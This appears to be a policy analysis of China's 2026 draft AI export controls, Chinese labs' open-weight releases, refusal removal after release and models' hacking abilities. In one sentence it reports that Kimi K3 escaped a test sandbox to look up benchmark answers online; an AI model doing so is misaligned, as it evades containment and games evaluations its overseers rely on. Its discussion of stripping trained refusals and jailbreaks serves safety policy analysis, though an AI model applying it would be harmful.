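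For large models in general, the ministries chose other criteria. A company may not export a model trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive official class, and needs a licence for one trained on "important data". A licence is also necessary if the model meets any one of three conditions, as 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, reported:

- training took at least 10^26 operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
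- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

Chinese models will probably exceed the size limit before they exceed the limit on training compute. Training takes about six operations per parameter in use for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, and many large models use only a small part of their parameters at a time. A hypothetical model that uses 50 billion parameters at a time and learns from 30 trillion tokens would take 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations to train, less than a tenth of the limit. The same model could have well over 2 trillion parameters in total.

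None of the three conditions depends on how dangerous a model is. A company that removed all hacking and weapons material from a model with 2 trillion parameters would still need a licence. The ranking is also an odd test, because a model can drop out of the top ten when a rival releases a better one. The thresholds for agents also concern competence. One covers planning technology that can split a job into at least 20 steps with sufficient accuracy, and another covers the use of at least 200 outside tools.

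The commerce ministry gave safety as a reason for the AI controls. Its spokesperson mentioned attacks on critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and the need to keep AI under human control. But the list also includes chip design and voice recognition, and Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes Chinese experts who spoke mainly of preventing the loss of core technology. 荣 sees in the controls the influence of Manus, an AI agent company that moved from China to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta. The Chinese government forbade the deal in April 2026 over the company's ownership rather than its agent's capabilities.

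The biomedical part of the draft covers a frontier risk but treats it as laboratory work. It prohibits exporting techniques for genetically modifying pathogens and for strengthening their traits by growing them over many generations. When the ministry explained the AI controls, it gave malicious code as an example but did not mention a model's knowledge of such techniques.

### Online access, deployment and open weights

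In its questions and answers on the draft, published in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the commerce ministry applies one test, which is whether restricted technology moves out of China. A foreigner who sends questions to a model in Hangzhou receives only answers, so no technology on the list has left the country.

| What a company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
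|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, app, website or online software | No export control |
| Puts a lightweight version on customers' devices | No export control |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |

With an automatic licence, a company declares the export and can go ahead almost immediately. Models whose weights are already public need no licence.

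The rule for online access happens to make sense as a safety measure, because the developer's system-level safeguards stay in place. The rule for open weights is much harder to justify on safety grounds. Installing a model for one known customer abroad would require an ordinary licence, while publishing its weights for anyone to download would require only an automatic one. A company could even avoid the ordinary licence by publishing the weights before installing the model, since the technology would then already be public. Safety is very unlikely to be the reason for the lighter treatment of open weights, which the ministry explains as support for open-source development.

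The automatic licence probably doesn't cover technology on the prohibited list, which nobody may export. If so, a developer could be barred from publishing a model whose hacking capabilities are classified as prohibited technology.

### The registration duty

The draft is not yet law, but since 16 October companies have been under a temporary requirement to register on a commerce ministry website before exporting anything on the list. The requirement covers selling the technology to a foreign owner, licensing it for use abroad and passing control of it to a foreign entity. It also applies to exports that were already under way on 16 October. Each company decides for itself whether its technology is on the list.

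Late on 22 October the CCTV-linked account reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing. 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) reports that MiniMax's registration covers some recent models and some unreleased ones. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) called this state approval, but the Chinese reports describe a registration. Foreigners could use DeepSeek's models before the company registered.

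Because the two companies only had to register, not obtain approval, their registrations provide almost no evidence about their guardrails. The ministry's stated aims are to learn what companies want to export and to prevent export risks, and its description of the duty does not call for a safety test. DeepSeek completed the procedure within a week of the announcement, although as of June it had disclosed no test of V4 for dangerous capabilities.

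The two examples have some commercial value. A founder of an AI start-up told Cailian Press (财联社) that small companies had held back abroad because they had to guess where the limits were. Small companies can now copy these examples.

The ministries took comments on the draft until 15 November. On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. Until one takes effect, companies must register but do not need the new licences.

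### The July consultations

Talks with the industry had been going on for months. In July, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had discussed limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* dates the talks to June and says the commerce ministry led them and the state planning agency was also involved. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the strongest future models inside China.

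Officials also discussed making it an offence under the National Security Law to steal or leak AI technology, and limiting the funding of AI start-ups, according to RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026). RANE adds that on 12 June the United States blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5, a model known for its ability to find software flaws. Beijing may have been considering a similar step.

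The July reports named Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, but not DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Tencent or Baidu. Officials may not have singled out those three companies, however. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) says that the talks were with companies "including" them, so others may have been present. The ministries also say that they heard from the main companies before publishing the draft. DeepSeek and MiniMax, though not named in July, were the first two companies reported to have registered.

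The talks didn't stop open releases. In August, Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, and Z.ai published those of GLM-5.3. Official pressure may have contributed to Z.ai's two-week delay, although the company cited only its own safety concerns.

### Three views of Beijing's direction

Observers disagree about whether Beijing will restrict open weights. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argued in July that openness and security would become harder to reconcile as Chinese models approached the frontier, because Beijing cannot control a model once its weights are public. Its main evidence was the talks, where the strictest option was to bar public release. It also noted that Xi had praised open source and called for early warning and emergency response systems in the same speech. After the October draft, another CNAS commentary described a potential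 shift away from open weights.

Cheung and Wang expect tiered governance, in which companies release basic models freely, put frontier models through a security review and keep the most sensitive ones in China. Their best evidence is that the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed these three tiers at a roundtable of China's Supreme People's Court in May. By late July, the CCTV-linked account was explaining the idea to the general public.

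They also give reasons why Beijing would want to keep some models open. Open models help compensate for China's shortage of computing power, let domestic chipmakers adapt their products to the latest models, and give developing countries a reason to side with China. In July, 29 countries joined a new Chinese-led AI organisation, and the October draft promises the organisation's members easier access to technology.

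Cheung and Wang's security argument is less convincing. They say that the government and the military need the weights to run models offline on secret data. That is true, but a developer can give them a copy without publishing the weights. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of the largest models changes little, since few people have the computers to run them at a dangerous scale. But Z.ai depends on such releases, and a criminal could use a model to attack one hospital without running it at scale.

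In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) thinks Beijing has not decided whether to restrict these models. He reads Xi's speech as an old formula that gives development and security equal weight and leaves open how to balance them. The government could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 and did not, so it evidently found the risk acceptable.

Webster also considers what might change officials' minds. He doubts that they fear dissidents with chatbots, because they already watch the Chinese internet closely. A major cyberattack or proof that a model could help make a pathogen seems more likely to alarm them. Even then, they might require companies to remove dangerous material from the training data rather than ban the model's release. Because Chinese models trail American ones by about six months, officials may also expect any disaster to happen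 in the United States first, which would give them time to react.

Webster's argument and the other two predate the draft, apart from the later CNAS commentary. The draft fits tiered governance best, because it sorts technologies into prohibited, restricted and free. But it is milder than Chen's scheme. Chen wanted a security assessment for frontier open-source models, while the ministries propose an automatic licence for them. In October, Concordia AI concluded that the controls are "not the end of open weight".

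Still, the draft would make a later restriction easier. A developer of a restricted model would have to declare an open release to the ministry, which could end automatic licensing after an incident. Webster is right that nobody outside the government knows what kind of incident would prompt this, and officials may not know either.

### Which companies the controls would affect

| Developer | Named in the July reports | Reported to have registered in October | Main exposure under the draft |
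|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | No | Yes | Open release of future flagships |
| Alibaba | Yes | No | Private installations of closed models abroad |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | Open release; vulnerability discovery |
| Moonshot | No | No | Open release of its single flagship |
| MiniMax | No | Yes | Open release and overseas licensing |
| ByteDance | Yes | No | Small while it sells only online access |
| Tencent | No | No | Small while it sells only online access |
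| Baidu | No | No | Private installations of Ernie 5.0 abroad |

According to *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026), Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but 荣 counts it among the world's top ten models, which would be enough to bring it under the draft controls. All three are exempt because their weights are already public. Baidu's Ernie 5.0 exceeds the size limit and is closed, so it is not exempt. The draft is therefore formally strictest with a closed model, whose developer keeps the most control over its use. In practice, the controls would affect Baidu only if it wanted to install Ernie on servers abroad.

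The draft gives Alibaba an advantage over the start-ups, because Alibaba can run a closed model in its own data centres outside China and probably get an automatic licence. A start-up without its own cloud has to serve foreign users from China, publish the weights or apply for an ordinary licence. Small companies therefore have another reason to publish their weights.

If Beijing later replaced automatic licences with real reviews, Moonshot and DeepSeek would then suffer most, since they rely heavily on open releases to reach foreign users. ByteDance and Tencent would hardly be affected. This possibility gives Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai a reason to show that their open models are safe to publish. Moonshot may have removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro in October for this reason, but it could equally have been thinking of foreign customers or the damage the model might do.

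Z.ai has the most at stake in the draft's restrictions on hacking capabilities. It took part in the July talks, publishes its weights, and advertises the ability that the draft would restrict. A strict reading of the two cyber items could prevent it from releasing a model openly, while a lenient reading would leave its online scanning service and downloads largely unchanged.

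## How releasing weights changes the value of guardrails

A company that publishes a model's weights can't enforce its system-level safeguards on copies that others run. As UK AISI points out, the company also can't improve a safeguard that turns out to be weak or withdraw the model.

A model whose weights are released still has its trained refusals, but users can remove them, sometimes by accident. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that retraining a model for a harmless purpose can weaken its refusals, and that standard tests often miss the change.

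### What a refusal is worth after release

Suppose 1,000 people each try once to get harmful help from a downloaded model. Of these, 900 simply type the request, and the other 100 know how to remove the trained refusals or can get a copy without them. If the refusals fail one time in ten, 90 people in the first group and all 100 in the second get help, for a total of 190.

Now the company spends heavily and makes its refusals ten times as reliable. Only 9 people in the first group succeed, but all 100 in the second still do, so the total falls from 190 to 109, or by 43%. On a closed model, where nobody can remove the refusals, the same improvement would have cut successful misuse by 90%. The 100 people it fails to stop are probably the most worrying, since they have already shown some skill and persistence.

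A company that publishes its weights gets less protection from the same spending on guardrails. It still has reason to spend something on them, because trained refusals protect the users of its own chatbot, most people never modify a model, and the Chinese filing standard tests the model's own output. But these reasons apply more to content safety than to preventing help with weapons or hacking.

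If this incentive were the main influence on companies, open-weight models should refuse much less than closed ones, but the evidence for that is mixed. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 resisted jailbreaks better than any other Chinese model that Tong and colleagues tested. Concordia AI found open-weight and closed models about equally safe except in biology, where the open-weight ones did worse. That exception fits the argument, because someone planning a biological attack is likely to be determined enough to remove the refusals, but it is weak evidence because it covers one subject in one report.

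Two other precautions keep more of their value after release. A company can leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has fewer harmful capabilities for anyone to unlock, or it can delay or cancel the release.

| Model | Weights | Precautions against hacking | What an outside copy keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Two weeks after the model | Request screening, monitoring, trained refusals, early access for partners | The refusals, until someone removes them |
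| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | About twelve days after the model | Security material left out of training | The gap in its training, until someone fills it |
| Qwen4-Max (November 2026) | Closed | Attack material left out of training | There are no public copies |

Moonshot left itself little time to reconsider releasing the weights of the earlier Kimi K3. It launched the model in mid-July and promised the weights by 27 July, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. It released them on schedule, even though K3's safeguards had not stopped the model from attempting exploits in the British and American government tests.

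Constantin reported that K3 drew criticism in August for escaping from a test sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers online. By then the weights were public. Moonshot could change its own service or train the next model differently, but it could not correct the copies of K3 that people had already downloaded.

### What Moonshot left out of K3.1 Pro

K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. GLM-5.3 is likewise built on the same base model as GLM-5.2. K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 both became much better at hacking in the later stages of training, so their developers could influence this ability without training a new model from scratch.

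Z.ai calls GLM-5.3's cyber capability "emergent" in its model card. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Both accounts could be true if practice at finding flaws also made the model better at exploiting them, though "emergent" still makes the result sound more accidental than it was.

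Moonshot also saw hacking ability rise during the later training of K3.1 Pro. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the rise to two sources. One was security material mixed into the general data for mid-training, a stage between initial training and final tuning. The other was security tasks used in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. For the open release, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

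Moonshot then measured the effect using recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. For each task, the model received the source code, a compiled copy of the program and a short hint. It had three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing with the usual defences switched on.

The released version scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% without the cuts, a relative fall of about 10.5% (9.5 / 90.5). The failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19.0%, but the fall in the success rate matters more to an attacker. Someone trying to break into a server is little hindered by the extra failures if the model still succeeds about four times out of five.

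The published percentages also suggest that the test was very small. Besides its scores for the two versions of K3.1 Pro, Moonshot reported 33.3% for K3 and 85.7% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The four scores match 7, 17, 18 and 19 tasks solved out of 21.

| Model | Reported score | Tasks solved, if there were 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
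| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% | 19 |

The test could have had a multiple of 21 tasks, such as 42, but 21 is the simplest fit. If it had 21, the measured effect of the filtering is only two tasks. Two equally good models, each with a six in seven chance of solving any task, would differ by two or more tasks in the expected direction about a quarter of the time. This test is therefore weak evidence that the filtering worked, though it may well have.

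Even taken at face value, the result shows how much hacking ability comes from ordinary coding practice. On the 21-task reading, further training without the cuts would have added 12 tasks to K3's 7, while the filtered version added 10. At least on this test, most of the gain remained after Moonshot removed the security material, though its filter may have missed some. A company that wants to sell an excellent coding model probably can't avoid making it fairly good at hacking too.

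The limit of three attempts also matters. If attempts at a task succeeded or failed independently, the released model would succeed about 42% of the time on a single try and the unfiltered one about 54%. Five tries would bring the released model to 94%, above the unfiltered model's score with three. Extra attempts would help less than this in practice, because a model will fail some tasks however often it tries. But an attacker who has downloaded the model can keep trying for the cost of running it.

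#### Checking the claim from outside

Moonshot did not publish the test, so nobody else can repeat it or confirm that the two versions differed only in the security material. The company also did not report what happens when someone trains the missing skills back in. A developer can estimate this before release by retraining its own model for misuse and testing the result. That would be a better guide to the danger of open weights than the released model's score, because a determined attacker can modify the model.

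An outside test of K3.1 Pro came in December, a month after the weights went online. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports tests on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the agency's earlier ones. K3.1 Pro did about as well on them as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June, and was the first open-weight model to reach that level. Neither model completed the agency's hardest network. UK AISI reported no refusals from K3.1 Pro.

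This shows that even after the filtering, K3.1 Pro is among the most capable models at cyberattacks that anyone has released, although headlines in October had reported reduced hacking skills. It doesn't show how much difference the filtering made, because UK AISI had no unfiltered version to compare. The model might have done even better with the security material left in.

Moonshot's stated aim was narrower than those headlines suggested. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company said it did not want to release open weights that would extend the "absolute frontier" of cyber capability. Maier reports that Moonshot also said K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. UK AISI considers Mythos 5 representative of the closed frontier in June, four months before K3.1 Pro was announced, and its finding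 puts K3.1 Pro level with that frontier rather than behind it. Moonshot could still be right if it meant stronger models from July, but those would only just meet the three-month minimum.

### What Z.ai's two weeks could achieve

Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights until 28 August to allow time for safety evaluation and hardening. Until then, only vetted security partners could use the most sensitive exploit features, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

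A delay like this could give defenders a head start. On the day of the announcement, Z.ai opened a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. According to news.baeke.info (2026), 53 had been disclosed and the other 2,383 were under embargo, which keeps a flaw's details secret while the software's maintainers prepare a fix. The flaws had gone undiscovered for 26.6 years on average.

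After 28 August, anyone with enough computing power could use the same model to look for the same flaws. Security researchers usually give maintainers about 90 days to fix a problem before publishing it, and many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. Maintainers are very unlikely to have fixed more than 2,000 flaws in two weeks. Z.ai may have started warning them earlier, since some of the findings presumably predate the announcement, but the ledger shows that much of the work remained.

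Anthropic gave defenders much longer than Z.ai did. In April, about four months before the GLM-5.3 weights came out, it announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted the model to trusted defenders. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Anthropic could keep the restriction in place for as long as it liked because it never planned to publish the weights, while Z.ai's head start had to end the day it released them.

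There is little sign that the two weeks also made the model itself safer. Z.ai released the weights with the same CyberGym, ExploitBench and ExploitGym scores it had announced two weeks earlier, so either the hardening did not reduce the model's hacking ability or Z.ai reported no new tests of it. Z.ai may have improved the refusals instead, but it published no before-and-after figures. Anthropic's researchers still got past the released model's safeguards most of the time. The refusals might have been even weaker in mid-August, in which case the hardening helped but not enough.

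Third, a developer can use a delay to learn something that changes its decision. Z.ai said it used the time for a comprehensive evaluation, but it had announced the length of the delay in advance and did not publicly specify what result would have made it cancel the release. A company with a published framework could have said, for example, that it would keep the weights closed if the model completed a certain kind of attack without help. Without such a threshold, outsiders can't tell whether a company used the delay to evaluate the model or only waited.

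*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI took a more favourable view in August. He saw the delay as a sign that open-weight risks in China were being managed in a more sophisticated way. Moonshot's filtering two months later partly supports his view. Z.ai had set a precedent that an open release needs a safety justification, which may prove more useful than anything it did during the two-week delay.

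#### The licence and the hardware

Z.ai attached one condition to the GLM-5.3 weights that resembles a safeguard. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重* (2026), Li Zixuan, described as the head of Z.ai, said that companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must undergo a security review before offering the model to others as a service. Everyone else may run, retrain and commercially use the model without a review.

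The licence condition targets the wrong companies to prevent misuse. It applies to giant cloud providers, which already have security departments and a lot to lose from hosting a dangerous service. It exempts small hosts with no filters, and a criminal running a private copy would probably ignore it. The condition makes more sense as a way to keep some control over large firms that could compete with Z.ai's own API, though that is a guess about its purpose.

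Hardware is a more effective obstacle. Cornelißen gives 217 GB of memory as the minimum for running GLM-5.3, far more than an ordinary computer has. The model has 753 billion parameters, so this figure allows little more than two bits per parameter and must refer to a heavily compressed copy, which may perform less well. A curious teenager is unlikely to run this at home, but a criminal group could rent the machines or use a host that doesn't vet its customers. The model's Hugging Face page showed 410,074 downloads in one month and listed 37 compressed versions. Automated systems probably account for many of the downloads, but there are clearly far too many copies for anyone to recall.

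### Guard models and closed flagships

Alibaba has tried to supply the missing filters. In September 2025 its Qwen team published Qwen3Guard, a family of small open-weight models that check another model's inputs and outputs. One version reads a whole request or answer and labels it safe, controversial or unsafe. Another checks an answer piece by piece as the main model writes it.

The middle label lets each service choose how strict to be. A children's app could block everything controversial, while a research tool might allow it. The smallest version has 0.6 billion parameters, less than a thousandth of GLM-5.3's size, so running it adds little to the cost of a large chatbot. The tool screens for politically sensitive content as well as violence, crime, self-harm and jailbreaks, so a Chinese company could use it both to meet the CAC's requirements and for broader safety purposes.

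A published guard model restores a system-level safeguard only if the person running the main model wants one. A school or bank that hosts Qwen for its own staff can use it instead of building a filter, but an attacker would leave it out. Mistral also published a small guard model, Shieldstral, in 2026, according to The Next Web.

Alibaba went further with Qwen4-Max in November by keeping the weights closed, so its filters can screen every request that outsiders send. The company also removed attack material from the training data, though its reason for doing so is less clear because nobody can download the model. One possible reason is that filters can fail, and removing the material adds a second layer of protection. Another is that Alibaba planned open releases of the small and medium Qwen4 models. If they share training data with Qwen4-Max, one round of filtering would cover all the models.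 Alibaba has not confirmed this.

Baidu and Tencent have also moved towards keeping their flagship models closed after releasing the weights of earlier ones, and ByteDance has never released the weights of its leading Doubao models. The four start-ups still publish weights. This split matches the companies' sources of income much better than their statements about danger.

Closed companies can nevertheless improve their models' filters at any time, a safety option that companies give up when they release weights. The low refusal rate of ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-flash in the DeepSight tests suggests that closed companies do not always use this option. A closed model with poor filters may be no safer for an ordinary user than an open one.

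### Why companies publish weights at all

Four of the eight companies publish the weights of their best models, even though doing so makes guardrails less effective. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, gave Scientific American a mostly commercial explanation. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after launching K3 because it could not meet demand. Because the weights are public, companies with more computers can serve the customers Moonshot turns away. Those companies pay for the machines, and Moonshot's model still gains users and influence.

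Moonshot loses some sales when others host its model, but it can still sell subscriptions and access through its own API. Many customers will prefer to buy from the company that made the model, especially if that company offers the newest version first. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights nearly two weeks after launching the model, which made it the only seller during that time, though the delay may also have had other purposes.

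Licences let a company keep more of the benefit. K3's weights came with a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. K3.1 Pro also has its own licence, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, and GLM-5.3 does not use the MIT licence, a standard one that allows almost anything. The start-ups therefore seem to want to let anyone use their models while preventing large competitors from freely building businesses on them.

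Such licence terms are much less useful against misuse. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Chinese researchers used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes even though Meta's licence prohibited it. A licence can deter a company that has lawyers and a reputation, but not someone who is already planning a crime.

The commercial reasons also help explain why a company might filter its training data rather than withhold a model. If Moonshot had kept K3.1 Pro closed, it would have lost the outside hosts it depends on. Removing the security material lowered the model's score on a hacking test by about ten percentage points, but the model still came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. By its own figures, Moonshot gave up little that its customers would miss, which is a good reason for a company with one flagship model and too few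 computers to prefer filtering.

### The case for openness

One public benefit of releasing weights is outside scrutiny, since testers such as CAISI can run the models without asking their developers. UK AISI says some safety research needs the weights, including work by its own staff on what happens inside models. This scrutiny is limited because testers can't tell from the weights how a company trained the model. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that organisations should be cautious about models whose data and history they can't examine.

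Open-weight models can also give defenders help that closed models sometimes refuse. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because guardrails on leading American models had blocked its requests for help, according to Axios. Investigating a break-in requires reading attack code and asking what it does, which a filter can easily misclassify as planning an attack. With a downloaded model, the investigators could decide for themselves what was legitimate, and they did not have to send sensitive records of the breach to another company.

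Lower prices also help defenders. UK AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far. According to Aspen Digital, the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found that GLM-5.2 performed well against leading American models at investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities, at half the cost. A small charity or a volunteer who maintains old software may be unable to afford a top American model. Moonshot made a similar point about older systems that rarely get a security review.

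### The critics' answer

Low prices also help attackers, and critics doubt that defenders benefit equally. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, telling TechCrunch that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

Papadatos has the better argument about timing, at least for flaws that take months to repair. A model may find a hole in a hospital's software as quickly for the hospital as for a gang attacking it. The gang can use the hole the same day, while the hospital has to wait for the supplier's fix, test it and find a time to restart its machines. Delangue's point is stronger over a longer period, because a repaired flaw stays repaired for every user of the software, so fewer old flaws should remain after years of using such models. That process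 is probably still at its beginning, since more than 2,000 vulnerabilities are under embargo.

The critics can also accept the Hugging Face example without supporting open release. Hugging Face needed a model that would help a defender. A closed company could provide one to vetted security teams, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview and Z.ai did for two weeks. But vetting takes time and favours organisations with connections. A small company in the middle of a break-in might not have been vetted, and a foreign one might not be eligible. A well-run access scheme would meet part of this need, but nobody has yet shown how much would remain unmet.

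Closed models can have poor guardrails too, as supporters of openness sometimes point out. The Next Web reported that the research group Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, each of which works on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can fix a jailbreak for all their users, which Z.ai can't do for GLM-5.3.

Critics have a harder time showing that one company's restraint makes a difference. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's weights had been online since September, and by Moonshot's count the model was already slightly better at writing exploits than the filtered K3.1 Pro. An attacker who couldn't get K3.1 Pro would have used DeepSeek's model instead. This reasoning seems right for any single release that adds nothing new, but it becomes circular when every developer relies on it, because each can then use the previous release to excuse its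 own.

Özcan and colleagues propose to break the circle by having developers release a model openly only when they can credibly show that its risks are manageable, and restrict access to the others. When they wrote this in July 2025, they found no common standard for such decisions, so one company could freely release a model that another considered too dangerous. Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba still followed no common standard in late 2026, when each chose its own precaution.

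Moonshot's rule comes closest to a standard, but it is relative. If open models may do what closed models could do a few months earlier, the limit rises whenever OpenAI, Anthropic or Google releases something stronger. UK AISI's results suggest this is roughly what has been happening, with open-weight models trailing closed ones by four to seven months. The rule gives defenders time to prepare, which may be enough for hacking because they can repair software. It would be a poor rule for biology. If a closed model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, releasing the weights of an equally capable model would still be unsafe a few months later.

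## Foreign customers, foreign regulators and stock markets

A company that sells abroad has to deal with foreign customers, courts and regulators that a rival selling only in China can ignore. If this made developers more careful, MiniMax should be noticeably more careful than the other seven, because it earns most of its revenue outside mainland China.

### How much the companies earn abroad

MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports that 73.0% of the company's $79.0 million revenue that year came from outside mainland China. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports a lower share, 60.8%. Foreign sales more than tripled in a year, to $70.8 million, but mainland sales grew more than fivefold, to $45.7 million.

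The foreign share of Z.ai's revenue is harder to establish. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) put it at 11.6% for the first half of 2025, including 11.1%, or 17.9 million yuan, from South-East Asia. Those figures imply a total of about 161 million yuan, which matches Z.ai's revenue from installing models on customers' own machines, not its total revenue of 190.9 million. The 11.6% therefore excludes the cloud business, which brought in another 29.1 million yuan from an unknown mix of countries. Z.ai's foreign share of total revenue was between about 10%, if none of the cloud revenue came from abroad, and about 25%, if all of it did.

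By the first half of 2026, the cloud business made up 86.5% of Z.ai's revenue. Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) doesn't break down cloud revenue by country, so the foreign share could now be much higher.

| Developer | Share of revenue from outside mainland China |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | 73.0% in 2025, 60.8% in the first half of 2026 |
| Z.ai | Between about 10% and 25% in the first half of 2025, unknown since |
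| Alibaba Cloud | Unknown; Alibaba reports cloud revenue as one sum |
| Moonshot | Unknown; private company |
| DeepSeek | Unknown; private company |

Foreign customers matter because Chinese customers have paid little for text models. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan estimated that individuals in China spent only 0.6 billion yuan (about $80 million) on language models in 2024, while institutions spent 4.7 billion. In 2025 The Information reported that Chinese developers were in a constant price war and that business customers there had traditionally been reluctant to pay for software. Graylin and colleagues found one exception, video generation, which Chinese consumers and businesses do pay for. MiniMax sells a video generator, Hailuo AI, but DeepSeek doesn't have one.

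This weakness may be easing. Z.ai said that its average API price had roughly doubled since the start of 2026 while usage grew more than 40-fold, although The Standard's *Chinas Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half loss narrows* (2026) noted that rivals were cutting prices. Foreign users don't always bring in much revenue. According to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, the average customer of MiniMax's companion app (Talkie abroad, Xingye in China) spent about $5 in the first nine months of 2025. That figure had fallen as MiniMax sought more users abroad.

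### What business customers ask for

Companies that buy software often ask the supplier for a security certificate, such as ISO 27001, or an independent audit. These cover things like who can read the customer's data and what the supplier does after a break-in. They don't establish whether the model would help a stranger make a pathogen, which is a danger mostly to people other than the buyer and the supplier.

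A customer worried about its data can also run an open-weight model on its own machines, or rent a copy from an American cloud company, so that nothing it types has to reach China. This protects the customer's data without the developer changing its safeguards.

Cloud companies could demand more, since they decide which models to offer. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a commentary that favours American restrictions on Chinese models, found little sign that they do. Microsoft is the only major provider to publicly claim it specifically tested a Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft's documentation now says that models it doesn't sell directly, including open-weight Chinese ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". Customers are responsible for evaluating the risks.

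Business customers have a direct interest in getting some flaws fixed. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security holes when a prompt touched on subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive, according to Just Security. A bank that writes software with R1 would want DeepSeek to fix this, but it would gain almost nothing if DeepSeek's next model refused more questions about pathogens.

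Z.ai makes the strongest case that customers want safety. In August it told investors that enterprise customers decided whether to use a model in their production systems based on outside confirmation of Z.ai's security work. It restricts the most sensitive hacking functions to verified researchers, which is a real safeguard on its own service, and offers free security audits to the maintainers of open-source software. But Z.ai named no customer that had asked for the restriction, and it has other reasons to look responsible because it sells vulnerability scanning.

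Foreign buyers may also find the outside confirmation less reassuring than Chinese buyers do. Z.ai submits the flaws it finds to Chinese national databases. A body under the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, runs one of these databases, CNNVD. An American hospital might worry that the ministry could learn of a flaw in its software before a fix exists.

### Data-protection orders, courts and app stores

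DeepSeek's success with R1 in January 2025 drew regulators' attention to its app within days. On 30 January Italy's data-protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek had told the authority that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. Taiwan and Australia barred its products from government devices soon afterwards. In June Berlin's data-protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as unlawful, because DeepSeek hadn't shown that data it sent to China had protection equivalent to Europe's.

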